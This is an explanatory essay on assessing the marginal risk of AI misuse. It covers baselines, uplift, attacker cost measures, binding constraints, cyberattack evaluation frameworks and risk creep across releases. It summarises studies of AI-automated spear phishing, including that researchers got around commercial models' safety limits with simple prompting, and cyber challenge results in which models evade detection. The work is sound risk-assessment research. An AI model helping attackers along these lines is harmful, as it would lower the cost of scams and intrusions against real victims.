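# Which Costs to Count When Assessing the Marginal Risk of AI Misuse

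## What a marginal-risk assessment compares

A marginal-risk assessment estimates how much an AI system adds to the harm that people could already do without it. AI developers, government agencies and outside evaluators make these assessments when deciding whether to release a model, which safeguards to put around it, or whether the law should restrict it. The concern is deliberate misuse, such as using a model to run a scam, break into a network, make a pathogen or sway an election. An assessor can measure how much the model helps in terms of money, hours of work, the skill an attacker needs, or the number of attacks that succeed, and these measures can give different answers for the same model.

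Phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to click a harmful link, is an example. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 101 people recruited at and around universities. An email by human experts got 54% of its recipients to click, and emails that an AI tool researched and wrote on its own did equally well. An assessor who counted only successful attacks would therefore miss the tool's advantage over an expert phisher, which is that it saves labor. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per target. The tool needed no human time and about four cents in model fees per target. At those rates, reaching a thousand targets would take about 570 hours of work by hand, or about $40 in fees with the tool.

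Both numbers are fairly uncertain. Each group had about 25 people, so the standard error on each click rate is around 12 percentage points, and the true rates could differ even though the measured rates are equal. The 34 minutes are also not the time the experts spent. The experts wrote one email about a research collaboration, general enough for everyone in their group, while the tool wrote a separate email for each target. For 25 students and researchers, the shared email may well take less labour. It is unlikely to work on thousands of people with little in common, and at that scale the difference in labour is too large for such a correction to eliminate.

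Measuring time does not always suggest more added risk than measuring success rates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, which is not a significant difference. The AI group succeeded at one of the five tasks, growing cells in culture, about six days sooner, but the researchers found no significant difference in time on the other tasks.

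### Marginal risk, uplift and threat actors

Marginal risk is the risk with a given AI system minus the risk in a stated comparison situation, the baseline. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used a definition of this form in its 2024 report on models with openly available weights, which considered the additional risks and benefits of such models compared with closed models or other technologies. The baseline might be the technology of a past year, everything available today, or a competitor's model. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers' policies do not consistently specify which.

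Absolute risk is the total risk, including the risk that exists without the new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 2% chance of happening in a year without a new model and a 3% chance with it. The absolute risk is then 3% and the marginal risk is one percentage point. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, while a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the total. But small increments add up, so five models that each add one point would raise the chance from 2% to 7%, even though no single assessment would report more than one point.

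The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* argues that developers should coordinate so that nobody builds AI with unacceptable risks, and that judging each developer by its own increment makes the unacceptable total look normal. It adds that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is still large if the total is very large. This seems right as an objection to using marginal risk as the only test of what is acceptable. But anyone deciding about a particular model still needs to estimate what that model changes, and the objection doesn't apply to marginal risk used that way.

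Uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in what a person or group can achieve. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers estimate it by giving the AI to some participants but not others and comparing the two groups' performance. They call "uplift" a misnomer because access to AI does not improve performance in some of these studies. Organisations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

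Risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to uplift. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considered the possibility that a future repeat of the laboratory trial would find that AI multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A novice who can do the laboratory work must also want to cause an outbreak, obtain the materials and avoid the police.

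The threat actor is the kind of attacker the assessor assumes, described by skill, money, time, size and aim. A single developer policy can assume different actors for different dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that assumes a person without subject expertise for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a person with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking for cyberattacks. The choice of actor can change the result. In the phishing experiment, the AI tool did not improve an expert's click rate, but someone who would otherwise have sent ordinary spam would have gained 42 percentage points over spam's 12% click rate.

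### The six-step framework

The best-known procedure for assessing marginal risk came out of a dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Critics feared that a developer who publishes the weights can no longer watch what people do with the model or take it back. Defenders replied that much of the dangerous information was on the internet anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, thought that the two sides were often analysing different parts of the problem, and they adapted threat modelling from computer security into six steps:

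1. Identify the threat: name the form of misuse, how an attacker would carry it out, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, over and above the risk and defences already described.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk, by changing old defences or building new ones.
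6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

The order matters, because an assessor who starts at the fourth step has no baseline to compare against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has a similar sequence. Its modellers first estimate the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and only then estimate what the models add. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk to society.

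They also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated discovery of software vulnerabilities to be low for the models of early 2024, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let non-experts target specific people and produce the images in vast numbers.

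The two verdicts rest on different measures. The software verdict rests on a lack of evidence of completed attacks, while the image verdict rests on lower skill requirements, larger numbers and a more targeted product. If the authors had asked only whether someone could make the images, the marginal risk would have looked small, because someone already could. The fourth step requires evidence of a change but does not specify which measure should change. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps also give no way to weigh risks against the benefits of release and cover only dangers that people already know about.

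### Six things an assessor can measure

Six measures cover most of what assessors count. The table defines each one and gives its value, or its nearest equivalent, in the phishing experiment.

| Measure | What it counts | In the phishing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash the attacker spends | About four cents of model fees per email, and one cent for the sending domain |
| Time | Hours of human work, or days until the result | 34 minutes per target by hand, none with the tool |
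| Skill | Training and practical ability the attacker must have | Experts wrote the comparison email; experts also wrote the tool's prompts |
| Access | Whether the attacker can obtain what the attack needs | Public information about targets, and commercial models whose safety limits the researchers got around with simple prompting |
| Scale | Number of attempts, targets or victims | One shared email for 25 people, or a separate one for each target |
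| Quality | How well each attempt works, or how much harm a success does | 54% of recipients clicked in both cases |

Assessors should distinguish labour time from calendar time. The 34 minutes are labour time, while the six days in the biology trial are calendar time, during which participants worked on several tasks at once. An attacker with a job and no deadline may care mostly about labour time, while one trying to exploit a software flaw before it is patched may care mostly about calendar time.

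Skill and access are also easy to confuse, because a lack of either can stop an attack. A trained virologist without a laboratory lacks access, while an untrained person in a well-stocked laboratory lacks skill. Participants in the biology trial were close to the second case, because the organisers gave them a fully equipped laboratory but instructed them only in safety and the use of AI models. Their results are therefore some evidence about skill, but very little about how hard it would be to get equipment. NTIA's *Public Safety* covers both barriers, discussing models that help non-experts design weapons and weights that reach people who could not have developed such a model themselves.

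Money, time, skill and access are an attacker's inputs, while scale and quality describe the output. An assessor who adds up all six will count some changes twice. Take a phisher with 34 hours available, enough to write 60 personalised emails by hand. With the AI tool, the phisher can send the same 60 emails for about $3 and keep the 34 hours, or work those hours at the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $34.55, and spend the earnings on more than 23,000 emails. The first option is a saving in time and the second an increase in scale, but both come from the same improvement. The phisher can split the gain between them but can't have both in full. Inputs can also be double counted against each other. The 34 minutes needed to write one email by hand are worth nearly $20 at that US wage, or about $3 at the average Russian wage, and an assessor who adds that dollar value to the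 minutes counts one saving twice.

Outputs are closer to harm than inputs are. A phisher who reaches the same 60 people in an afternoon instead of a week does no extra damage, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm from the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. Inputs matter because they affect whether anyone makes the attempt. In the economic model of Heiding and colleagues, a human expert at US wages would earn about $31 an hour less from phishing than from an average job, while the automated tool would earn about $66 an hour more. These figures assume that 2.35% of clicks turn into money, a typical rate in legitimate marketing that the researchers used because they lacked data on criminals. At their lowest rate, 0.6%, even the automated attack loses money at US wages.

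### The risk of being caught

The table, like most lists of costs, omits the criminal's risk of arrest, exposure or retaliation. The cost formula of Heiding and colleagues includes the attacker's time, priced at a wage, and the fixed costs of an attempt, but it has no term for being caught. The omission could matter a good deal. If, to invent some numbers, a phisher put the chance of arrest at one in a thousand per email and the loss from arrest at $20,000, the expected loss would be $20 an email, slightly more than the value of the labour the tool saves. Being caught is different from being blocked, because a spam filter that stops an email lowers the attacker's chance of success but does the attacker almost no other harm.

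AI could raise or lower an attacker's risk of exposure. Using AI instead of an accomplice leaves one fewer person who might talk, but sending requests to a company's model gives that company a chance to notice. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can monitor closed models but not an open model running on the attacker's own computer, so two equally capable models may carry different risks of exposure. However, they doubt that monitoring would reliably catch every kind of misuse, since a request to find software flaws looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker.

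### Who uses the assessments

Developers use marginal risk to decide which dangers their policies should cover and how strong their safeguards should be. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends such policies especially for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI, for instance, reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe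 harm.

Evaluators supply much of the evidence but usually do not make the decision. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies, seven of which dealt with worst-case misuse. Researchers cannot recruit real terrorists or criminal hackers for such studies, so they test students or professionals instead. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely ever to be made public, for security or commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot check which costs the researchers counted.

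Governments have used marginal risk to decide whether to regulate. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighed restrictions on open weights against monitoring and against actively promoting openness, and recommended against restrictions. NIST, the US standards agency, drafted voluntary practices for developers in its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. State laws go further and specify amounts of harm. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage.

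Errors in some of these decisions are more serious because they are harder to correct. A developer that has underestimated the risk of a model on its own servers can add safeguards the next day, and a legislature can amend a law. A developer that has published the weights can stop further downloads from its own site, but it cannot recall the copies people already have.

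## Finding the costs that hold attackers back

A saving adds to risk if it leads someone to attempt an attack they would otherwise have given up on, or to attempt it more often. To find such savings, an assessor splits the attack into stages, estimates what each one costs, and looks for the costs that stop people. For cyberattacks, a common division is the Cyberattack Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which has seven stages: studying the target, preparing the malicious code, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing the code, keeping contact with the infected machines, and stealing or damaging what the attacker came for.

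### Stages and binding constraints

Suppose an attack requires $60,000 for expert labour, $30,000 for materials and $10,000 for carrying it out. An AI system that cuts the labour cost by 90% lowers the total from $100,000 to $46,000. Someone with $50,000 could not afford the attack before and now can. Someone with $35,000 still can't, and couldn't even if labour were free, because materials and execution cost $40,000. Someone with $200,000 could already pay for two attempts and can now pay for four.

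If the attacker cannot obtain the materials at any price, the same AI changes nothing for any of these people. Access to materials is then the binding constraint, the requirement that stops the attack however far other costs fall. An assessor can test for a binding constraint by supposing that every other cost is zero and asking whether the attack would still fail. The largest cost is a poor guide, because in this example it is labour, not materials. The assessor should repeat the test when the costs change. Once labour has fallen to $6,000, materials make up 65% of the total, and even a perfect AI could save only another $6,000.

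Two obstacles can each be enough to stop an attack. If a plotter has neither the materials nor the skill and AI supplies only the skill, the attack still fails, and a test of the whole attack would show no effect. But the plotter now lacks only the materials, so a later theft of them would be much more dangerous than before. It therefore seems worth recording which obstacles AI has removed, even when the attack still fails.

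Some stages matter more than others because the attack cannot continue without them. The ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats running the malicious code and keeping contact with it as necessary stages. If every stage is necessary, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones.

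Multiplying the chances of success at each stage makes the result very sensitive to error. Anterola and colleagues estimated one attack's chance of success at 0.084 by multiplying stage by stage, and at 0.60 from test evidence about a recent model, and they left the sevenfold gap as an open question. No single stage has to be badly wrong to produce such a gap. If each of seven stages works 70% of the time, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time, compared with 60% if each stage works 93% of the time. Stage costs are added, so errors in them compound less, but they are still guesses. According to a rationale recorded for the ransomware model, estimates of how many attacks a group can run could easily be wrong by a factor of about three.

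### Cost per success

Most attacks fail, so the price of one attempt is a poor guide to the cost of a successful attack. If each attempt costs *C* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker pays *C* for the first attempt and has to start again with probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of a success, *V*, therefore satisfies *V* = *C* + (1 − *p*)*V*, which gives *V* = *C*/*p*. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare language models on test questions. A binding constraint corresponds to *p* = 0, which makes the expected cost infinite.

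The table applies it to invented numbers.

| Method | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Average attempts needed | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $500 | 5% | 20 | $10,000 |
| With AI | $50 | 2% | 50 | $2,500 |
| With AI, plus $100 to check each result | $150 | 2% | 50 | $7,500 |
| With AI, plus $150 to check each result | $200 | 2% | 50 | $10,000 |

In the second row, each attempt is less than half as likely to work, but the attack costs a quarter as much. The AI would remain cheaper than the old method unless its success rate fell below 0.5%, yet an evaluator who compared only success rates would conclude that the AI was worse.

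Erol and colleagues measure what a new model adds by how much it lowers the cost of the cheapest available method, including human experts. In this example, the reduction is $7,500. If the AI worked only 0.4% of the time, it would cost $12,500 per success and add nothing, because attackers would keep using the old method. The same study found that models with a low price per attempt could be expensive per correct answer. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, with a human expert as the fallback, the expected cost per problem was $2.85 with OpenAI's o1 and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, which is much cheaper per attempt. On two-digit addition, which both models could do, GPT-4o mini was about 350 times cheaper.

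An attacker also has to check which attempts failed and discard their results. This cost applies to every attempt, so the total for each success rises as the success rate falls. At $150 per check, the AI's advantage in the table disappears. For a break-in, the check is often nearly free because the attacker can see whether the program got into the system. For a chemical or biological product, it may take laboratory work, and a wrong answer may waste weeks. The formula should also count the attacker's expected loss from arrest per attempt, since fifty attempts give the police more chances to catch the attacker than twenty.

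The assumption that attempts are independent is often false. A 2% success rate could mean that the AI succeeds at random once in fifty tries, or that it always succeeds against 2% of targets and never against the others. A thief who doesn't care who they rob pays about $2,500 per success in both cases. In the second case, an attacker who wants to get into one particular company would probably never succeed. An evaluator can tell the cases apart by repeating the attempt on each target and reporting the results for each one.

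An attacker with limited money may also care more about the chance of succeeding at all than about the average cost. With $2,500 and no checking costs, the attacker could make fifty independent AI attempts and have a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with 23% for the five attempts the old method allows.

### When one cost can replace another

Expressing everything in dollars makes sense only if dollars can buy what the attacker lacks, as they often can. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, cites a market that paid roughly $100 to $180 per thousand compromised computers in developed countries. A criminal who did not know how to infect a computer could therefore buy one for less than twenty cents. Where such a market exists, an AI that teaches the skill saves the criminal about the market price, plus the time and risk of dealing with other criminals.

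Hiring is much harder for a plot that would horrify most of the people able to help with it. Suppose that only the tenth expert a plotter approaches agrees, and that each of the nine who refuse has a 20% chance of going to the police. The chance that none of them reports the plot is about 13%. A higher salary might persuade someone sooner, but it wouldn't stop those who refuse from going to the police. An assessor who valued an AI's help at an expert's wage would badly underestimate it, because the AI replaces a search that would probably have ended the plot. This holds only if the AI can supply the missing skill, which is disputed for hands-on laboratory work.

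Attackers can also be held back by something they use up and cannot easily buy more of. Herley argues that stealing bank passwords was easy but getting the money out was hard, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them. Thieves needed "money mules", people who accept a transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule could handle only one or two transfers before the bank noticed, so the supply of mules limited how much thieves could take, and stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances. AI would therefore have added little harm by doubling the number of stolen passwords, but could have added a lot by recruiting mules.

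Herley's figures date from around 2010 to 2012, and constraints like this one can disappear without AI. He mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, only as another possible way to make money. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) calls ransomware a popular choice with a high expected profit per victim. An assessor who takes a binding constraint from the older literature should check that it still limits attackers.

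### Attacks that have to pay for themselves

For criminals who want money, an attack must also be profitable. Herley's condition is that the average gain must exceed the average cost, including the cost of failed attempts, finding victims and turning access into cash. Many technically easy attacks do not meet this condition. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing that someone's password is their dog's name. This may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

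Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked much less than doubles the cost. Ordinary spam is scalable, but attacks that take human effort for each target are not, and he included spear phishing, which uses information about the victim, among these. The phishing tool that Heiding and colleagues tested has largely removed that effort. Its cost still rises in proportion to the number of targets, but it is only about four cents per target, so Herley's classification no longer describes what limits the attacker.

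Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. By Herley's calculation, the attacker must find visible traits that are 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. This is extremely hard. Mammograms, after decades of research, flag women with cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women without it. But if AI cuts the cost of each attack by a factor of 100, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the traits need to be only five times as common. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier Herley paper, argued that targeted attackers need victims whose wealth is both visible and concentrated in few hands. They need this much less when attempts are so cheap. A saving in one stage can therefore relax a constraint in another, an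 effect that assessors will miss if they estimate the cost of each stage separately.

One-time costs limit which systems are worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* uses a simple model in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a program to exploit it. If that cost is $100,000 and each victim yields $10, an attack is profitable only if the software has more than 10,000 vulnerable users. If AI lowers the cost to $1,000, the threshold falls to 100. Criminals have mostly ignored software with only a handful of users, and this reasoning suggests that was partly because attacking it would have been unprofitable. An assessor who looked only at attacks on popular programs would see the same attacks at a lower cost and miss the new targets.

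None of this restrains someone who isn't trying to make a profit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers attacks on infrastructure that many financial AI agents share. The infrastructure is well defended and an attack on it invites retaliation, so a profit-seeking criminal may well prefer softer targets. A state preparing to disrupt an enemy's economy may hardly care about the cost. In the paper's model, costs reduce the number of ordinary attacks but don't prevent the worst ones. This result assumes that such an attacker exists, which seems reasonable for some governments. A fall in price from $100,000 to $46,000 is close to irrelevant to them, so it is more useful to ask which requirements money cannot buy.

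### Google DeepMind's cost framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present the fullest assessment method built on attackers' costs in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a steep fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or out of reach for less capable attackers. They object that defenders cannot learn what to protect from a model's score on hacking puzzles. They propose to measure changes in cost by tracking a representative basket of attacks, roughly as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

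The researchers filled the basket by drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. They favoured attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI.

The next step is a bottleneck analysis. The assessor considers how much time, effort and specialist knowledge human attackers have traditionally needed for every stage of each attack, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets, then judges how far AI could lower those costs. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if the attacker faces significant hurdles there. This is looser than a binding constraint, since a stage can be difficult and expensive without stopping a determined attacker.

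The framework then calls for tests aimed at the bottlenecks, with four metrics:

- *Time to completion* is how quickly the AI, or a person using it, finishes the task compared with a baseline such as unaided human performance.
- *Success rate* is how reliably the AI completes the task.
- *Capability level required* is how much expertise the user still needs. The researchers suggest inferring it from signs such as how complex the prompts have to be.
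- *Scalability* is how well the AI can repeat the task across many targets.

Neither money nor access has its own metric. This omission may matter little for hacking, because attackers can buy or download much of what they need. A version for biological weapons would need to add a metric for access, or it could show falling costs for an attack that nobody could carry out.

Finally, the assessor combines the measurements into a "cost differential score", possibly as an average weighted by how common or how critical each attack or bottleneck is. A higher score means the model could do more to change the economics of cyberattacks. The paper describes this calculation but does not report a score for any model.

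Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, on 50 new challenges. Each challenge gave the model at most 30 commands to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. It solved 12 of the 50: both trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The paper's table of successes includes one hard challenge, so this breakdown may be off by one. Across all 1,270 attempts, the model succeeded 16% of the time. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out a complete attack or significantly help with a high-impact one.

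These results are now out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts 11 of the 12 hard challenges as solved, although the model completed none of 13 new challenges that simulated whole attacks. The report counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. This is a sensible test of whether a model can do something at all, but it leaves the cost very uncertain. If an attempt cost $5, a model that succeeded once in 10 attempts would need about $50 per success and one that succeeded once in 200 would need about $1,000, but the report would count the challenge as solved in both cases.

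The report also describes how Google DeepMind estimates costs in practice. Its staff studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, they asked one or two experts what every stage had cost, and they estimated how much of each stage AI might eventually automate. They used this work to interpret the test results and to judge how much cheaper the model would make high-impact attacks on average. One or two experts per attack is few, given how inaccurate such estimates can be, and an average saving can obscure the stage that holds attackers back. In the invented example, the average saving is 54% whether or not the attacker can get the materials.

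### Combining unlike costs in one score

The comparison with inflation is only partly helpful, because hours, success rates and levels of expertise have no common unit. A consumer price index adds up prices in the same currency and weights them by what households buy. Anyone who combines hours, success rates and expertise must decide how much of one is equivalent to how much of another.

The weight given to each cost can reverse the result. Suppose one AI model cuts the time an attack takes by 80% and the expertise it requires by 10%, while another cuts the time by 10% and the expertise by 60%. If both costs count equally, the first model scores 45 and the second 35, so the first looks more dangerous. If expertise counts twice as much as time, the first scores 33 and the second 43. A state agency with a staff of trained hackers would gain more from the first model, while a beginner working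 alone would gain more from the second. The weights therefore contain an assumption about who the attacker is, and scoring each type of threat actor separately would at least make that assumption visible.

Weighting attacks by how common they are gives almost no weight to those that are rare because they have been too expensive for almost everyone, even though a fall in their cost might have a larger effect than another fall in the cost of phishing. Weighting by severity corrects for this but relies on judgments about events that have seldom or never happened. Any weighted average also lets a large saving at one stage make up for no saving at another, while an attacker has to get through every necessary stage.

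A single score could still be useful for tracking successive models, as long as the basket and the weights stay fixed. The estimates for each stage are more informative for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, and outsiders who disagree with the developer's weights can apply their own. Developers currently do most of this assessment themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, advises companies to map out misuse scenarios and find the bottlenecks where AI could help an attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues do not say who should choose the weights, so the company that wants to release the model will choose them unless a regulator or an outside evaluator does.

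## Choosing the baseline

The same AI model can have a large, small or even negative marginal risk, depending on what the assessor compares it with. Suppose an attacker who uses a new model succeeds 22% of the time. The table compares this figure with six baselines, using invented numbers.

| Baseline | Chance of success | Change with the new model | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
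| No AI | 5% | +17 points | How much has AI as a whole changed the danger? |
| Tools of a fixed past year, here 2023 | 8% | +14 points | How far has the danger moved since then? |
| All current tools | 20% | +2 points | What would releasing this model change? |
| The developer's previous model | 17% | +5 points | Is this model more dangerous than the last one? |
| A competitor's model | 19% | +3 points | Would an attacker gain by switching? |
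| A hired human expert, without AI | 30% | −8 points | Is the model as good as help an attacker might buy? |

The choice of baseline matters just as much for the other measures. If a model does in two hours what takes an expert 40, it saves 38 hours compared with the expert, but only one hour compared with a competitor's model that takes three.

Most of the 17 points in the first row would exist without the new model. An attacker who could not use it would use other current tools and succeed 20% of the time, so withholding it would remove only two of those points. A no-AI baseline hides this, and it is also getting harder to estimate from past incidents, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does, because attackers in more recent incidents are more likely to have had help from AI.

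A fixed-date baseline doesn't change between assessments, so assessors can compare results from different years. But it mixes the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that has changed since that date. If cheaper equipment alone would have raised the chance of success from 8% to 12% by now, four of the 14 points have nothing to do with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar objection. A fixed-date baseline may also already include AI, since attackers in 2023 could use GPT-4.

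The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to test, because the developer can run the same tests on both models. The comparison shows whether an earlier safety decision still holds. It is of little use if the previous model was already dangerous, and it leaves out everything other developers have released. A comparison with one competitor's model is also incomplete, because attackers might do better with another tool or with several together. In the example, they reach 19% with the competitor's model and 20% with everything available.

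Only the human expert baseline gives a negative result, which would be reassuring if attackers could hire an expert. Outside misuse, this kind of comparison is often reasonable. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the existing process it would replace, because organisations often lack the correct answers needed to score either one alone. A business already has its old process, but an attacker may never have had access to an expert. For that attacker, the model adds 17 points rather than subtracting eight.

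### Small increases that add up

The current-tools baseline rises whenever someone releases a more helpful model. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, and a rule forbids any release that raises the current success rate by more than two percentage points. If five developers each release a model in turn, they could all follow the rule and together raise the success rate to 20%.

| Release | Chance of success afterwards | Increase over current tools | Increase over the original 10% |
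|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 12% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 13% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 14% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 15% | 1 point | 5 points |

If each model is compared with current tools, all five pass, and together they raise the chance of success from 10% to 15%. Five more such models would also pass and would raise it to 20%. When the baseline is the original 10%, the third model fails, and the chance stays at 12% if everyone obeys the rule.

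In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern systems and might include only the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

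One critic of marginal risk points out that a company could also get around a limit per release by dividing an unacceptable increase among several releases that are each acceptable. A limit on how much each company may add per month would prevent that, but it would not limit the industry as a whole. If ten companies each added one point a month, the total would rise by ten points a month.

A limit on the total would solve the arithmetic problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar change by regulators of American rocket launches, who replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. In the example, a shared limit of two points would leave each of the five developers 0.4 points. However, a launch has one operator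 who can trade one danger against another, while five AI companies would need an agreement or a regulator to divide the allowance, or the first two releases would use it up.

### Absolute and relative increases

A limit on marginal risk should be set in percentage points, deaths or dollars, not as a percentage of the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that if deaths from heart attacks and from shark attacks both rose by 5%, the rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse. If heart attacks killed 100,000 people and sharks killed 20, to use invented numbers, a 5% rise would mean 5,000 more deaths from heart attacks and one more from shark attacks.

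A relative limit also becomes looser as the baseline rises. Suppose each new model may raise an attack's chance of success by up to a tenth of its current value. If the chance starts at 10%, the first model may add one percentage point and the eighth almost two. Eight models that each stay within the limit can therefore more than double the chance, to about 21%.

Relative figures are common partly because they are easier to obtain. An experiment can show that participants with AI succeed twice as often as those without it, but it can't show how many people outside the experiment will attempt the attack or how skilled they are. Doubling an attacker's chance of success adds one in a million if the chance was one in a million, but ten percentage points if it was 10%. An assessor needs an estimate of the baseline risk to turn the ratio into an absolute increase, and Koessler and colleagues say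 that this estimate has to come before anyone sets the threshold. A rough estimate may be enough, because an error of a factor of ten would not confuse the two cases above.

### Duplicate models

The marginal risks of individual models do not always add up to their combined effect. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 40% of the time with model A, model B or both. Once either model is available, the other adds nothing. Both developers can then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero over current tools, although their models together have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points.

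The order of release determines who appears responsible. If A comes first, its developer has to report 30 points, and B's developer can follow a week later and report none. A rule based on current tools would therefore reward companies for waiting until someone else has released a dangerous model. An assessor could average over the two possible orders, which assigns 15 points to each model. This divides responsibility fairly, but 15 points is not the effect of any actual decision, since withdrawing one model would not lower the risk and withdrawing both would lower it by 30 points.

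Lawyers know the problem from the "but-for" test, under which a defendant's action caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Koessler and colleagues propose the same test as a minimum requirement for blaming harm on a model. In the example, neither A nor B meets it. Meta's 2025 policy raised the same problem in practice, because it counted a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally capable models could each enable a catastrophe and neither would be critical, although Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

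Some courts have dropped the but-for test in such cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can argue that the other four would have made the worker ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues think AI developers could face similar liability, especially if a company recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor had none.

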